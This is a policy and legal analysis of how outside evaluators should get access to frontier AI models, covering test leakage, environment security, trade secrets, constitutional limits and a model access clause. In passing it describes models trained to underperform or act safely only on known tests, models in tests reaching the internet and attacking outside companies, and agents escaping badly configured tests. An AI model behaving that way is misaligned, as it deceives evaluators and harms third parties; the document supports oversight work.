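Evaluators face the risk that their test questions leak into a model's training data. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. Leaks can be accidental, and a contract or a promise not to log the questions doesn't rule them out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) raises the worse possibility that a developer who knew the questions could train its model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only on them.

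The conflict is narrower than it first appears, because the developer can detect some threats without reading prompts. Stealing a terabyte of weights requires transferring a terabyte of data, and the developer can record who connected, when, and how much data left. It also knows who its evaluators are. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues note that to catch an anonymous attacker who spreads queries over many accounts, a provider would have to pool all its users' queries, which creates privacy risks of its own.

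Misuse is harder to detect this way. A request for help with a real cyberattack takes up a few kilobytes and may look just like a test question, even to someone who reads it. The evaluator could keep complete, encrypted transcripts for a fixed period and hand over the relevant ones if something goes wrong. This would help an investigation but wouldn't stop the harm. Automated monitoring, which could also run inside an enclave, could alert the developer without revealing the questions, but someone would have to be available to act on the alerts.

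A reasonable default would be for the developer to log connections and data volumes, and for the evaluator to keep the content. A count of outgoing bytes reveals very little about a test, but without one a theft might go unnoticed. The Commission could divide the records the same way when it uses its power to have logging disabled.

### The evaluator's own security

How much security an evaluator needs depends on what it holds. An evaluator using a restricted interface mainly has to protect its passwords, access keys and transcripts. One with a copy of the weights has to withstand the same attackers as the developer, possibly including foreign intelligence services. Requiring that level of security from evaluators who only send prompts makes little sense and would exclude many small organisations and universities.

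The incidents of summer 2026 showed that evaluators also need to secure the test environment. Neither Anthropic nor the security firm Irregular knew that machines in their tests could reach the internet. According to Anthropic, checking every possible route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the mistake sooner. The tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data, but this did not protect the outside companies that the models attacked. Anthropic now thinks that test environments, including those of outside firms, increasingly need the same standard of security as any other system its models run in.

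If evaluators pay for secure access, the work will go to a few large firms, and a developer could keep others out by setting requirements they can't afford. If the developer pays in cash, the evaluator may come to depend on the developer. It seems better for the developer to provide secure facilities, such as a room, computers or an enclave, and to cover its own supervision costs. In Trask and colleagues' enclave design, the only special power of the party renting the machine is to switch it off. A developer could therefore pay for the enclave without seeing the tests, though the contract should require it to explain any early shutdown.

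A public authority could also build a secure site for many evaluators to share. The Commission's rules already allow something similar, because an expert it appoints can rely on someone else's security protocols. A shared site would cost less than equipping each evaluator separately, and small organisations could do sensitive work there without keeping any of the material themselves.

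## Trade secrets, confidentiality and legal limits on compelled access

A developer can limit how much data leaves its servers, but only the law can restrict how an evaluator uses what they remember. In both the EU and the United States, a government has considerable freedom to make a company disclose its secrets to someone bound to keep them confidential, but much less freedom to publish them. Developers and evaluators therefore argue more about what evaluators may tell the public than about what they may see.

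### What counts as a trade secret

According to *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025), almost any business information can be a trade secret if the company keeps it secret, for instance through security measures and confidentiality agreements, and if it is valuable because competitors don't have it. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive uses nearly the same test.

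Model weights clearly qualify as trade secrets, and developers have little other legal protection for them. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that weights come from a mathematical process and so lack the human author that US copyright law requires. Patents don't cover abstract ideas, such as a description of a new model architecture. But trade secret protection ends once the information becomes public.

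Training methods can also qualify as trade secrets, including knowledge of what doesn't work. It is less certain that test results qualify. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, notes that companies can more easily claim specific details than general descriptions, because competitors can use the details to copy their work. By that reasoning, the data mix behind a jump in virology scores is probably a trade secret, while the finding that a model can help a novice grow a virus would be harder to claim because it gives competitors much less to copy.

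Showing a trade secret to an evaluator doesn't end its protection if the evaluator has a duty to keep it confidential. Developers already share secrets with employees and contractors on those terms. A law that compels access should impose that duty itself, so that protection doesn't depend on how well each contract is written.

### Secrecy rules in the EU

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the European Commission, and everyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their task, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission's procedural regulation applies the same limits to the independent experts it appoints. It also binds them to Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which forbids officials from revealing companies' confidential information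 even after they leave their posts.

The Trade Secrets Directive lets companies sue people who unlawfully obtain, use or disclose their secrets. But obtaining a secret is lawful under the directive where EU law requires or allows it, so a provider can't refuse a valid access order just because its weights are secret. The provider would have to argue that the order itself is unlawful.

If the Commission orders a provider to let experts fine-tune its model, the provider has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. It could argue that the Commission skipped a required step, gave inadequate reasons or could have learned enough by querying the model. Suing doesn't suspend the order, so the provider would also have to ask the court's president for a suspension. To get one, it must show an arguable case, a risk of serious and irreparable harm, and a balance of interests in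 its favour. The ruling on suspension would probably matter most, because the main case could easily outlast the model's commercial life. A provider that refused access in the meantime would risk a fine, although the EU courts can cancel or reduce it.

A competition case involving Facebook, now Meta, suggests that an AI provider that challenges an order for access might win better security conditions without stopping the evaluation. In 2020 Facebook challenged an order to hand over internal documents that matched broad search terms. The president of the General Court suspended part of the order until the two sides had set up a virtual data room for documents containing sensitive personal information. The court rejected the main challenge in 2023, and Meta appealed.

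The Commission also rules on secrecy claims once it opens formal proceedings. It can require a company to justify its claims document by document, and can treat information as non-confidential if the company misses the deadline. If the Commission wants to disclose information despite the company's claim, the company has one week to object. The Commission can overrule the objection, but must then wait at least another week before disclosing, which gives the company a short time to go to court.

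Evaluators' secrets are also at some risk here. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the entire unredacted file, which could include test questions an evaluator submitted as evidence. They are not allowed to pass these on to the provider, and in exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

### Does access take a developer's property?

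In the United States, a developer could argue that compelled access violates the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), about test data that pesticide makers had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. If the law guaranteed secrecy when Monsanto submitted its data, the agency owed compensation for disclosing the data or using it to approve competitors' products. It owed nothing for data submitted after that guarantee ended.

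*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) went further in protecting companies. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish cigarette ingredients if doing so could reduce risks to public health. As Hattingh notes, the state had never promised secrecy, but the court found that tobacco companies could reasonably expect it. According to Musser, the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publication would completely destroy the companies' property in their trade secrets. The other weighed the economic harm, the companies' expectations and the character of the government's action.

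An evaluator's access looks much easier to defend under either approach. If an evaluator fine-tunes a model on the developer's premises and keeps the details confidential, competitors learn nothing and the developer can go on selling the model. The state also has a strong interest in preventing mass casualties. Publishing the developer's training recipe would be harder to defend. The Massachusetts Senate's proposal allows trade secrets to be cut from evaluators' public reports, which makes it much safer because *Philip Morris* binds federal trial courts in Massachusetts.

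Forced entry to a building raises a separate problem. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter it. The Court distinguished health and safety inspections that a business accepts in return for a permit or similar benefit. The Illinois and Massachusetts clauses mostly avoid this issue because they let the developer decide whether to require that materials be reviewed on site.

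The takings argument is now before the courts in xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law because xAI hadn't shown that such general summaries threatened any trade secret. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on 18 November xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, to reverse that ruling. The court had not published a decision ten days later. Hattingh doubts xAI's claim but concedes that disclosure to regulators might serve part of the public interest, which supports confidential access over publication.

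Under *Monsanto*, a state that promises to keep everything an auditor sees secret may also have to compensate companies if it later publishes some of it. Musser suggests avoiding such promises where possible, and sending disputes over compensation to arbitration first, as the pesticide law did. Hattingh would bar developers from redacting trade secrets that the public needs in order to understand catastrophic risks. It makes sense to settle these questions now, while the industry has few established expectations.

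### Searches and the right to object first

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as people from unreasonable searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand. Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Ordinance Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records* explains that the Court voted five to four against the rule because it gave hotels no chance to have a demand reviewed before complying.

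The same problem arose with a Texas law that let the attorney general demand a company's records immediately. A trial court blocked its use against Spirit, an aircraft-parts maker. The Fifth Circuit (2025) agreed that the trial court's reasoning was correct when it ruled, but the Texas Supreme Court had since interpreted the law as allowing a company to seek review before handing over records.

A developer would have trouble using *Patel* against the Illinois audit. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so the developer would first have to show that an auditor it chose and paid was acting for the state. The developer could also refuse a request and argue its case in court before paying any penalty. A challenge based on *Patel* would be stronger against government inspectors with a right to immediate access.

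It might also work against a law whose fines grow while a company is in court. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would license private verifiers, sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer that spent 90 days contesting a single demand could risk

90 × $1 million = $90 million,

which might deter it from objecting at all. Congress could avoid this by letting developers ask a judge for a quick ruling and pausing the fines until then.

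The government might reply that prior review isn't always necessary in closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun dealing. State laws specific to frontier AI have been in effect for less than a year, so this argument looks weak. Business groups would also fight it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Wheely USA Inc. v. New York Second Circuit* argues that a trial court in another case applied the exception too broadly.

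### Compelled speech

The First Amendment is a bigger threat to the reports that developers must publish than to evaluators' access. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that courts apply when a law makes a company publish something:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
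- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review**, named after a 1985 case, is the most lenient. It covers purely factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures, and most laws pass.

In the xAI case, the judge applied the intermediate standard and warned that xAI might still win its speech claim later. A ruling on climate disclosures suggests which AI disclosures states may be able to compel. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), on 9 November the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and energy use. But it found that compulsory reports on climate-related financial risk were probably unconstitutional, because they made companies predict uncertain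 events and express value judgements on a contested subject.

A statement that a developer tested a model on 3 March resembles an emissions figure, but an estimate of the remaining risk that the model will help kill more than 50 people looks more like a climate-risk report. California's frontier law therefore seems vulnerable, because it requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. The state could reply that preventing mass deaths is a more compelling interest than informing investors, and that AI developers know their own models better than any company knows the future climate. The climate ruling is also preliminary and doesn't bind courts in Illinois or Massachusetts.

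Confidential access avoids most of this, because showing test logs to an auditor doesn't require the developer to tell the public anything. Massachusetts also has a safer way of publishing the results than Illinois, because its evaluators would publish reports under their own names and the developer would only link to them. An Illinois developer must publish the auditor's report. A Massachusetts developer could still object to linking to criticism of its product. A successful challenge to the reporting duties would also hurt auditors indirectly, because the Illinois auditor mainly checks compliance with those duties.

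### How a confidentiality clause can defeat access

A developer can honour an evaluator's right to see everything and still prevent the evaluator from verifying the developer's results, by restricting how the material is used. For example, the records might show that a model completed 20 of 400 dangerous biology tasks, or 5%. The developer could let the evaluator read all 400 transcripts in a supervised room, but forbid copying them, taking notes or running code.

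Many of the failures are refusals. If 250 of the 380 failures were refusals, the model succeeded in 20 of 150 genuine attempts, or 13%. To calculate this rate, the evaluator has to classify 400 transcripts and remember the counts. It can't repeat the test to see whether the model would succeed 20 times again, or 60. If the developer later disputes the 13%, the evaluator has no record to support it.

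A few extra permissions would fix this:

| Permission | What the evaluator could then do |
|---|---|
| Take notes that stay on site | Count the refusals reliably |
| Run code on the transcripts | Regrade every answer by a different method |
| Run the model | Repeat the test |
| Have a sealed copy of the records kept | Defend the finding in a dispute |

Evaluators can take notes and use code without taking anything off the developer's premises, so a ban on removing material doesn't justify a ban on notes or code. Latham & Watkins points out that the Illinois act expressly lets developers restrict note-taking. Legislators could add that no security measure may stop an evaluator from reproducing a result it has to assess.

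### Who decides what the public sees

| Arrangement | Who publishes the report | Who decides what to cut |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Developer | Developer |
| Massachusetts evaluation (proposed) | Evaluator | Unclear |
| Commission evaluation | Commission, if it chooses | Commission, subject to court review |
| METR's pilot in four companies | METR | Each company, for its own non-public information |
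| METR's autumn 2026 project at Anthropic | METR | Anthropic, for sensitive evidence |

An evaluator's right to publish is less useful if the developer controls the evidence. In METR's pilot with four companies, the companies cut several interesting details that supported METR's main claims. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what the assessor and the public should see.

Developers have reportedly sought more control over evaluators' publications in negotiations than their public statements suggest. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had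 sought significant control over publication. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information.

Measures under discussion to stop embedded evaluators from taking secrets to a rival include having employees watch them work and barring them from working at another company at the same time. Barring simultaneous work is reasonable for individuals, but applying the rule to whole organisations could rule out embedded versions of METR's four-company pilot and make evaluators more dependent on a single client.

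Someone other than the developer should be able to overrule a redaction. Hattingh proposes that developers send their redactions, with reasons, to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing from the company. US rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government contest secrecy claims, and members of the public can ask it to do so.

### How the Digital Services Act handles secrets

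The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois audit as part of a trend that includes the EU's Digital Services Act. That law requires the largest online platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit, give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, and answer its questions. The auditor must keep what it learns confidential, but this duty must not impair the audit.

The platform may remove confidential information from the published report, but it must send the complete report to the Commission and its national regulator, with reasons for the cuts. In Illinois, officials receive a redacted copy instead. Illinois could adopt the European approach by amending one clause. The attorney general could then judge whether a cut hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

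Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that thinks an approved researcher's data request would expose trade secrets has 15 days to ask for a change, and must suggest another way to provide the data. The regulator then decides. Under a similar rule for AI evaluators, a developer unwilling to export activations would have to offer an alternative, such as running the evaluator's code where the model is hosted.

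The comparison has limits because a complete report on a frontier model might include working jailbreaks. Officials could read those parts at the developer's site instead of storing them.

### Evaluators' own legal exposure

An evaluator who reveals too much can face claims for breach of contract and misuse of a trade secret. A narrow exception in US law lets individuals disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This would protect an evaluator who tells the attorney general that a developer lied in its published framework, but not one who tells a journalist or who reports a dangerous model when no law has been broken. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive is broader because it also protects people who reveal misconduct to serve the general public interest.

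When an evaluator works for several developers, one developer may also suspect it of passing secrets to a competitor. Courts seem to require more than suspicion. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI lost a case over former employees because it hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information.

Researchers who test a public product without permission have no such contract with the developer, but they may break its terms of use. The closest current case concerns two nonprofits that collected posts from X to study hate speech. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*, one appeals judge questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. Even if the nonprofits win, they will have spent years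 in court, which many small evaluators couldn't afford.

Evaluators may also be liable to outsiders. If an agent escapes from a badly configured test and damages a company's systems, prosecutors would usually have to show that the evaluator intended to gain unauthorised access or knew it was doing so. The company could still sue for negligence, and would have a better case if the evaluator had deliberately connected the agent to the internet. Evaluators and developers should agree beforehand who pays for such damage, because a single claim could bankrupt a small nonprofit.

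## How much access a law should require

Existing rules mostly define evaluators' access with words such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "reasonably necessary", so a developer can offer much less than an evaluator asks for. A law that instead listed exactly what evaluators get would soon be partly out of date. The best compromise is probably for the law to set the terms that change slowly, such as which version evaluators test, how long they have and what they may publish, and for a regulator to adjust the depth of access as methods improve.

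### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues make the most detailed proposal. They define three levels of access, AL1 to AL3, and match them to the three standards in the EU Code's definition of "appropriate".

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries to checkpoints and helpful-only versions, written reasoning, filters on or off | Also fine-tuning, log-probabilities, sampling settings, filter responses | Also activations, gradients, logits, custom loss functions, full access to filters |
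| Information | System prompt, outline of training data, statements about internal results, design and performance of safeguards | Also tool connections and detailed evaluation methods | Also data breakdown, full internal reports, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suited to | Minor updates, models of low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step-changes, especially if release depends on the results |
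| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

Even AL1 is demanding. The evaluators who had Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a week before its release fell well short of it.

Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach", because developers have already provided most of its parts and can manage the remaining security risks. But several of their examples date from 2022 and 2023 and come from different companies, so they don't show that one company can provide everything at once for an unreleased model. No one had tried AL3 on closed models when Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026.

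They also point out that one kind of access can't fully replace another. An evaluator with the entire training dataset could still miss a hidden backdoor that would be easier to find in the model's internals. A law should therefore set a separate minimum for each kind.

### Conditions for a credible evaluation

AEF-1, a standard by Stosz and colleagues, starts from the individual evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published it in December 2025 as a standard and checklist, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The EU's AI Office has endorsed AEF-1's key provisions, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

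*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises AEF-1 as requiring at least open-ended queries and ideally access to internals. Evaluators also need enough time, enough computing power for exploratory tests, and control over their methods and how they present the results. The standard recommends fine-tuning access if users will be able to fine-tune the model. That is too narrow for a model someone might steal, because a thief can fine-tune it even if users can't.

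AEF-1 is weaker on conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the AEF-1 checklist covers evaluators' current work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not recent jobs or pending offers. He writes that one evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and the checklist answer was still "No". Some scientific journals require disclosures covering the previous four years. Copying that rule would exclude nobody, though someone in active job talks should probably step aside.

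Adan and colleagues add that evaluators need to control the infrastructure as well as the test. In an international exercise in 2025, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record that it ran the models itself. Across twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who designed the tests but depended on others' infrastructure had at most partial independence.

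### Whether developers act on the findings

More access is worth less if nobody acts on what evaluators find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence of responses to evaluators' findings. Its researchers collected 1,120 separate findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. They classed 211 findings as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks.

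Of these findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific, proportionate and attributed to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure probably overstates how often companies do nothing, because a company that quietly fixes a jailbreak without crediting the person who found it counts as not responding. But if a fix is secret, outsiders can't check that it works.

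If deeper access produced 50% more significant findings and companies still responded visibly to 14% of them, the number with a visible response would rise from 25 to about 38. If the law instead required responses and raised the rate to 50%, with no new access, the number would rise to about 90. This rough calculation treats all findings as equally important, and deeper access might reveal the most important one or make a finding harder to dismiss. Still, it suggests that a law on access should also require developers to respond. The Belfer researchers reach a similar conclusion after comparing AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

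In September, after developers had promised to open their operations to evaluators, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to ensure that the results are useful. Its distinction between access and evidence is a good one. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, and access to the weights wouldn't have settled which way of counting was right. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. An evaluator who treats an agent like a chatbot will learn little about it, even with deep access.

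Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. This gives evaluators and developers a way to decide how much access is enough. For example, to test the claim that monitoring covers every internal agent, an evaluator needs logs and permission records but probably not gradients.

### A fixed minimum or a flexible standard

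One argument for a fixed minimum is that it makes the law more certain. The Future of Life Institute (2026) supported the Commission's plan to name weights, infrastructure and employee-level access in its rules, partly because this reduces the risk of long legal battles. That matters because a lawsuit can last longer than the model is in use. A minimum also treats competitors equally. Under a vague standard, a developer that gives evaluators four weeks risks a delay and an embarrassing finding that a rival can avoid by giving them four days.

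Companies can also deliver less than they voluntarily promise. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the agreements fall short of the pledge. He still welcomes them, and thinks they may well satisfy a separate commitment OpenAI made under the White House Accord.

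The industry's Frontier Model Forum prefers "fit-for-purpose" assessments, and there are good reasons for some flexibility. If a law passed in 2024 had relied on models' written reasoning, the access it guaranteed would now be less informative than its drafters intended. Requiring gradients for every test would have imposed burdens for an uncertain benefit.

Singer and colleagues, in their report for the Carnegie Endowment, describe an evidence dilemma. If governments act too early, they may lock in ineffective policies, but if they wait, they may leave the public exposed to serious risks. California lets companies design their own safety practices while officials verify the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues think this will generate evidence for better rules later, but they also think California needs a stronger evaluation ecosystem. That seems right, though officials can't verify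 much if outsiders get too little access to produce the evidence.

CDT warns that a badly designed scheme could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. I think this is a reason to choose a law's scope carefully and make its duties precise, since a company can exploit a vague duty as easily as a narrow one.

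Legislators can resolve much of the disagreement by treating each term of access separately. Evaluators will still need several weeks in 2030, but they may have much better tools for reading activations. The statute can set how long evaluators get and let a regulator update the list of technical methods every year.

### Scarce evaluators and smaller developers

Few evaluators are available to use stronger access rights. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. Developers did 68% of these evaluations internally. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some had funding from the developers they helped evaluate.

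The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. The paper objects that safety claims currently rely on tests by developers or by firms the developers select. A clearinghouse could reduce that dependence, but training enough people would take years.

Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, argue that a mandate would itself help by giving new evaluators a reliable market. They expect small developers to benefit most, because those developers rely more on outside expertise and a larger market would lower prices. This is plausible in the long run, but in the first few years the largest companies could outbid everyone else for the few good evaluators.

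The cost depends heavily on the size of the developer. Suppose four evaluators work for 30 business days at $2,000 a day each, for a total of $240,000. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations costs about

3 × 10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $420 million.

The evaluation would add less than 0.1% to that. But the same evaluation would cost nearly 5% of revenue for a company that brings in $5 million and fine-tunes an open model to be good at hacking. Compute thresholds usually exempt such a company. A law that covers models by capability should provide public funding for small developers' evaluations or have government staff do them.

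### A worked access clause

Suppose a large developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. In the company's own tests, the model breaks into a practice network in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 1 of 10 for its predecessor. Here is a clause that would suit this case:

| Term | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Version | A helpful-only version with the filters off, which the developer must make if none exists, and the planned product with all safeguards on | The first shows what a thief could do with the model, and the second what a customer could do |
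| Depth | A large query quota, control over all text the model receives, log-probabilities, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; activations and gradients if the evaluator explains what question they would answer | The evidence is strong for fine-tuning and mixed for internals |
| Information | Agent software and setup guide, cyber material removed from training, internal cyber results with transcripts, known jailbreaks, and where the filters run | The evaluator can tell a setup mistake from a real limit |
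| Start date | Within five business days of the internal result, and before the model can change the company's code or start training runs | An agent this good at hacking is a risk before its release |
| Duration | 30 business days, the last 10 on the version planned for release | Long tests need several rounds, and the model may change |
| Place of work | Remote, or on site for activations and confidential records; the weights stay with the developer | None of these tests needs a copy of the weights |
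| Security | Vetted staff, expiring accounts, and a practice network with no route to the internet, checked by a second team; the developer logs connections and data volumes, and the evaluator keeps encrypted transcripts for a year | Setup mistakes have let models attack real companies, and the developer shouldn't see the test questions |
| Publication | The evaluator publishes within 30 business days of finishing; the developer can propose cuts, and the regulator gets the full report and settles disputes | Attack methods can stay secret, but a bad result can't |
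| Response | Within 20 business days of receiving the report, the developer publishes what it changed for each significant finding, or why it changed nothing | Documented responses are rare |
| Refusal | The regulator can order access; the developer can't release the model or expand its internal use until the evaluator has had the full 30 days | A fine may cost less than a delayed release |

This is roughly AL2, with parts of AL3 on request. Charnock and colleagues also suggest AL2 for significant jumps in capability.

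The start date for evaluators' access is the most unusual term. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. But if access depends on the results of a developer's own cyber tests, the developer could avoid granting it by not running them. The law should therefore require a standard cyber test before staff start using any new model as an agent.

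The 30 days allow for long agent runs. If a round takes two days to run and two days to review and repair, an evaluator can use the first 20 days for four days of setup and four rounds. The last ten leave time for two rounds on the final version and two days of writing. This need not delay the release much, because the companies in METR's pilot had internal models about two months, or roughly 43 business days, ahead of their public ones.

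The publication term follows the practice of SecureBio, a biosecurity evaluator that applies AEF-1. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information but not remove unfavourable results, and it says whether any cuts materially affect its conclusions. The evaluator should also describe the access it received, as called for in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

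The hold on release is the harshest term, so it needs limits. It depends on access, not on the test results, and the 30 days start when the developer offers everything the clause requires, so a slow evaluator can't block a release. If the two sides disagree about activations, the developer can provide the rest and ask a judge to decide, and the hold shouldn't apply in the meantime. If no qualified evaluator is free within 20 business days, the regulator should do the test itself or publicly waive it.

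### The terms for a minor update

Four months later, the developer prepares a cheaper version of the model. It has fine-tuned it on customer-service conversations, and its own tests show no gain in hacking. The evaluator's tests already work, so several terms can be relaxed:

| Term | Minor update |
|---|---|
| Version | Unchanged |
| Depth | Queries only |
| Information | A list of changes and the new internal cyber results |
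| Start date | Ten business days before release |
| Duration | Five business days |
| Place of work | Remote |
| Security | Unchanged |
| Publication | A short addendum to the earlier report |
| Response | Only for new findings |
| Refusal | The developer can't release the update, but its staff can keep using it |

Charnock and colleagues would allow less depth for minor updates but keep the 20 days. Five days should be enough here because the evaluator is repeating finished tests and can run them in parallel. Forty runs would cost about $6,700 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run on AISI's range.

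The security terms stay the same because the update can probably still break into networks. The evaluator also keeps the helpful-only version because it needs to compare equivalent versions.

If the evaluator finds a clear gain in hacking ability, or the developer gives the update powerful new tools, the full clause should apply again. The comparison should always be with the last model that went through a full evaluation, as the EU Code probably already requires. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least quarterly, which would make it less important to decide which updates are minor. Until there are enough evaluators to do that at every large developer, a full evaluation at least once a year would be a reasonable backstop.
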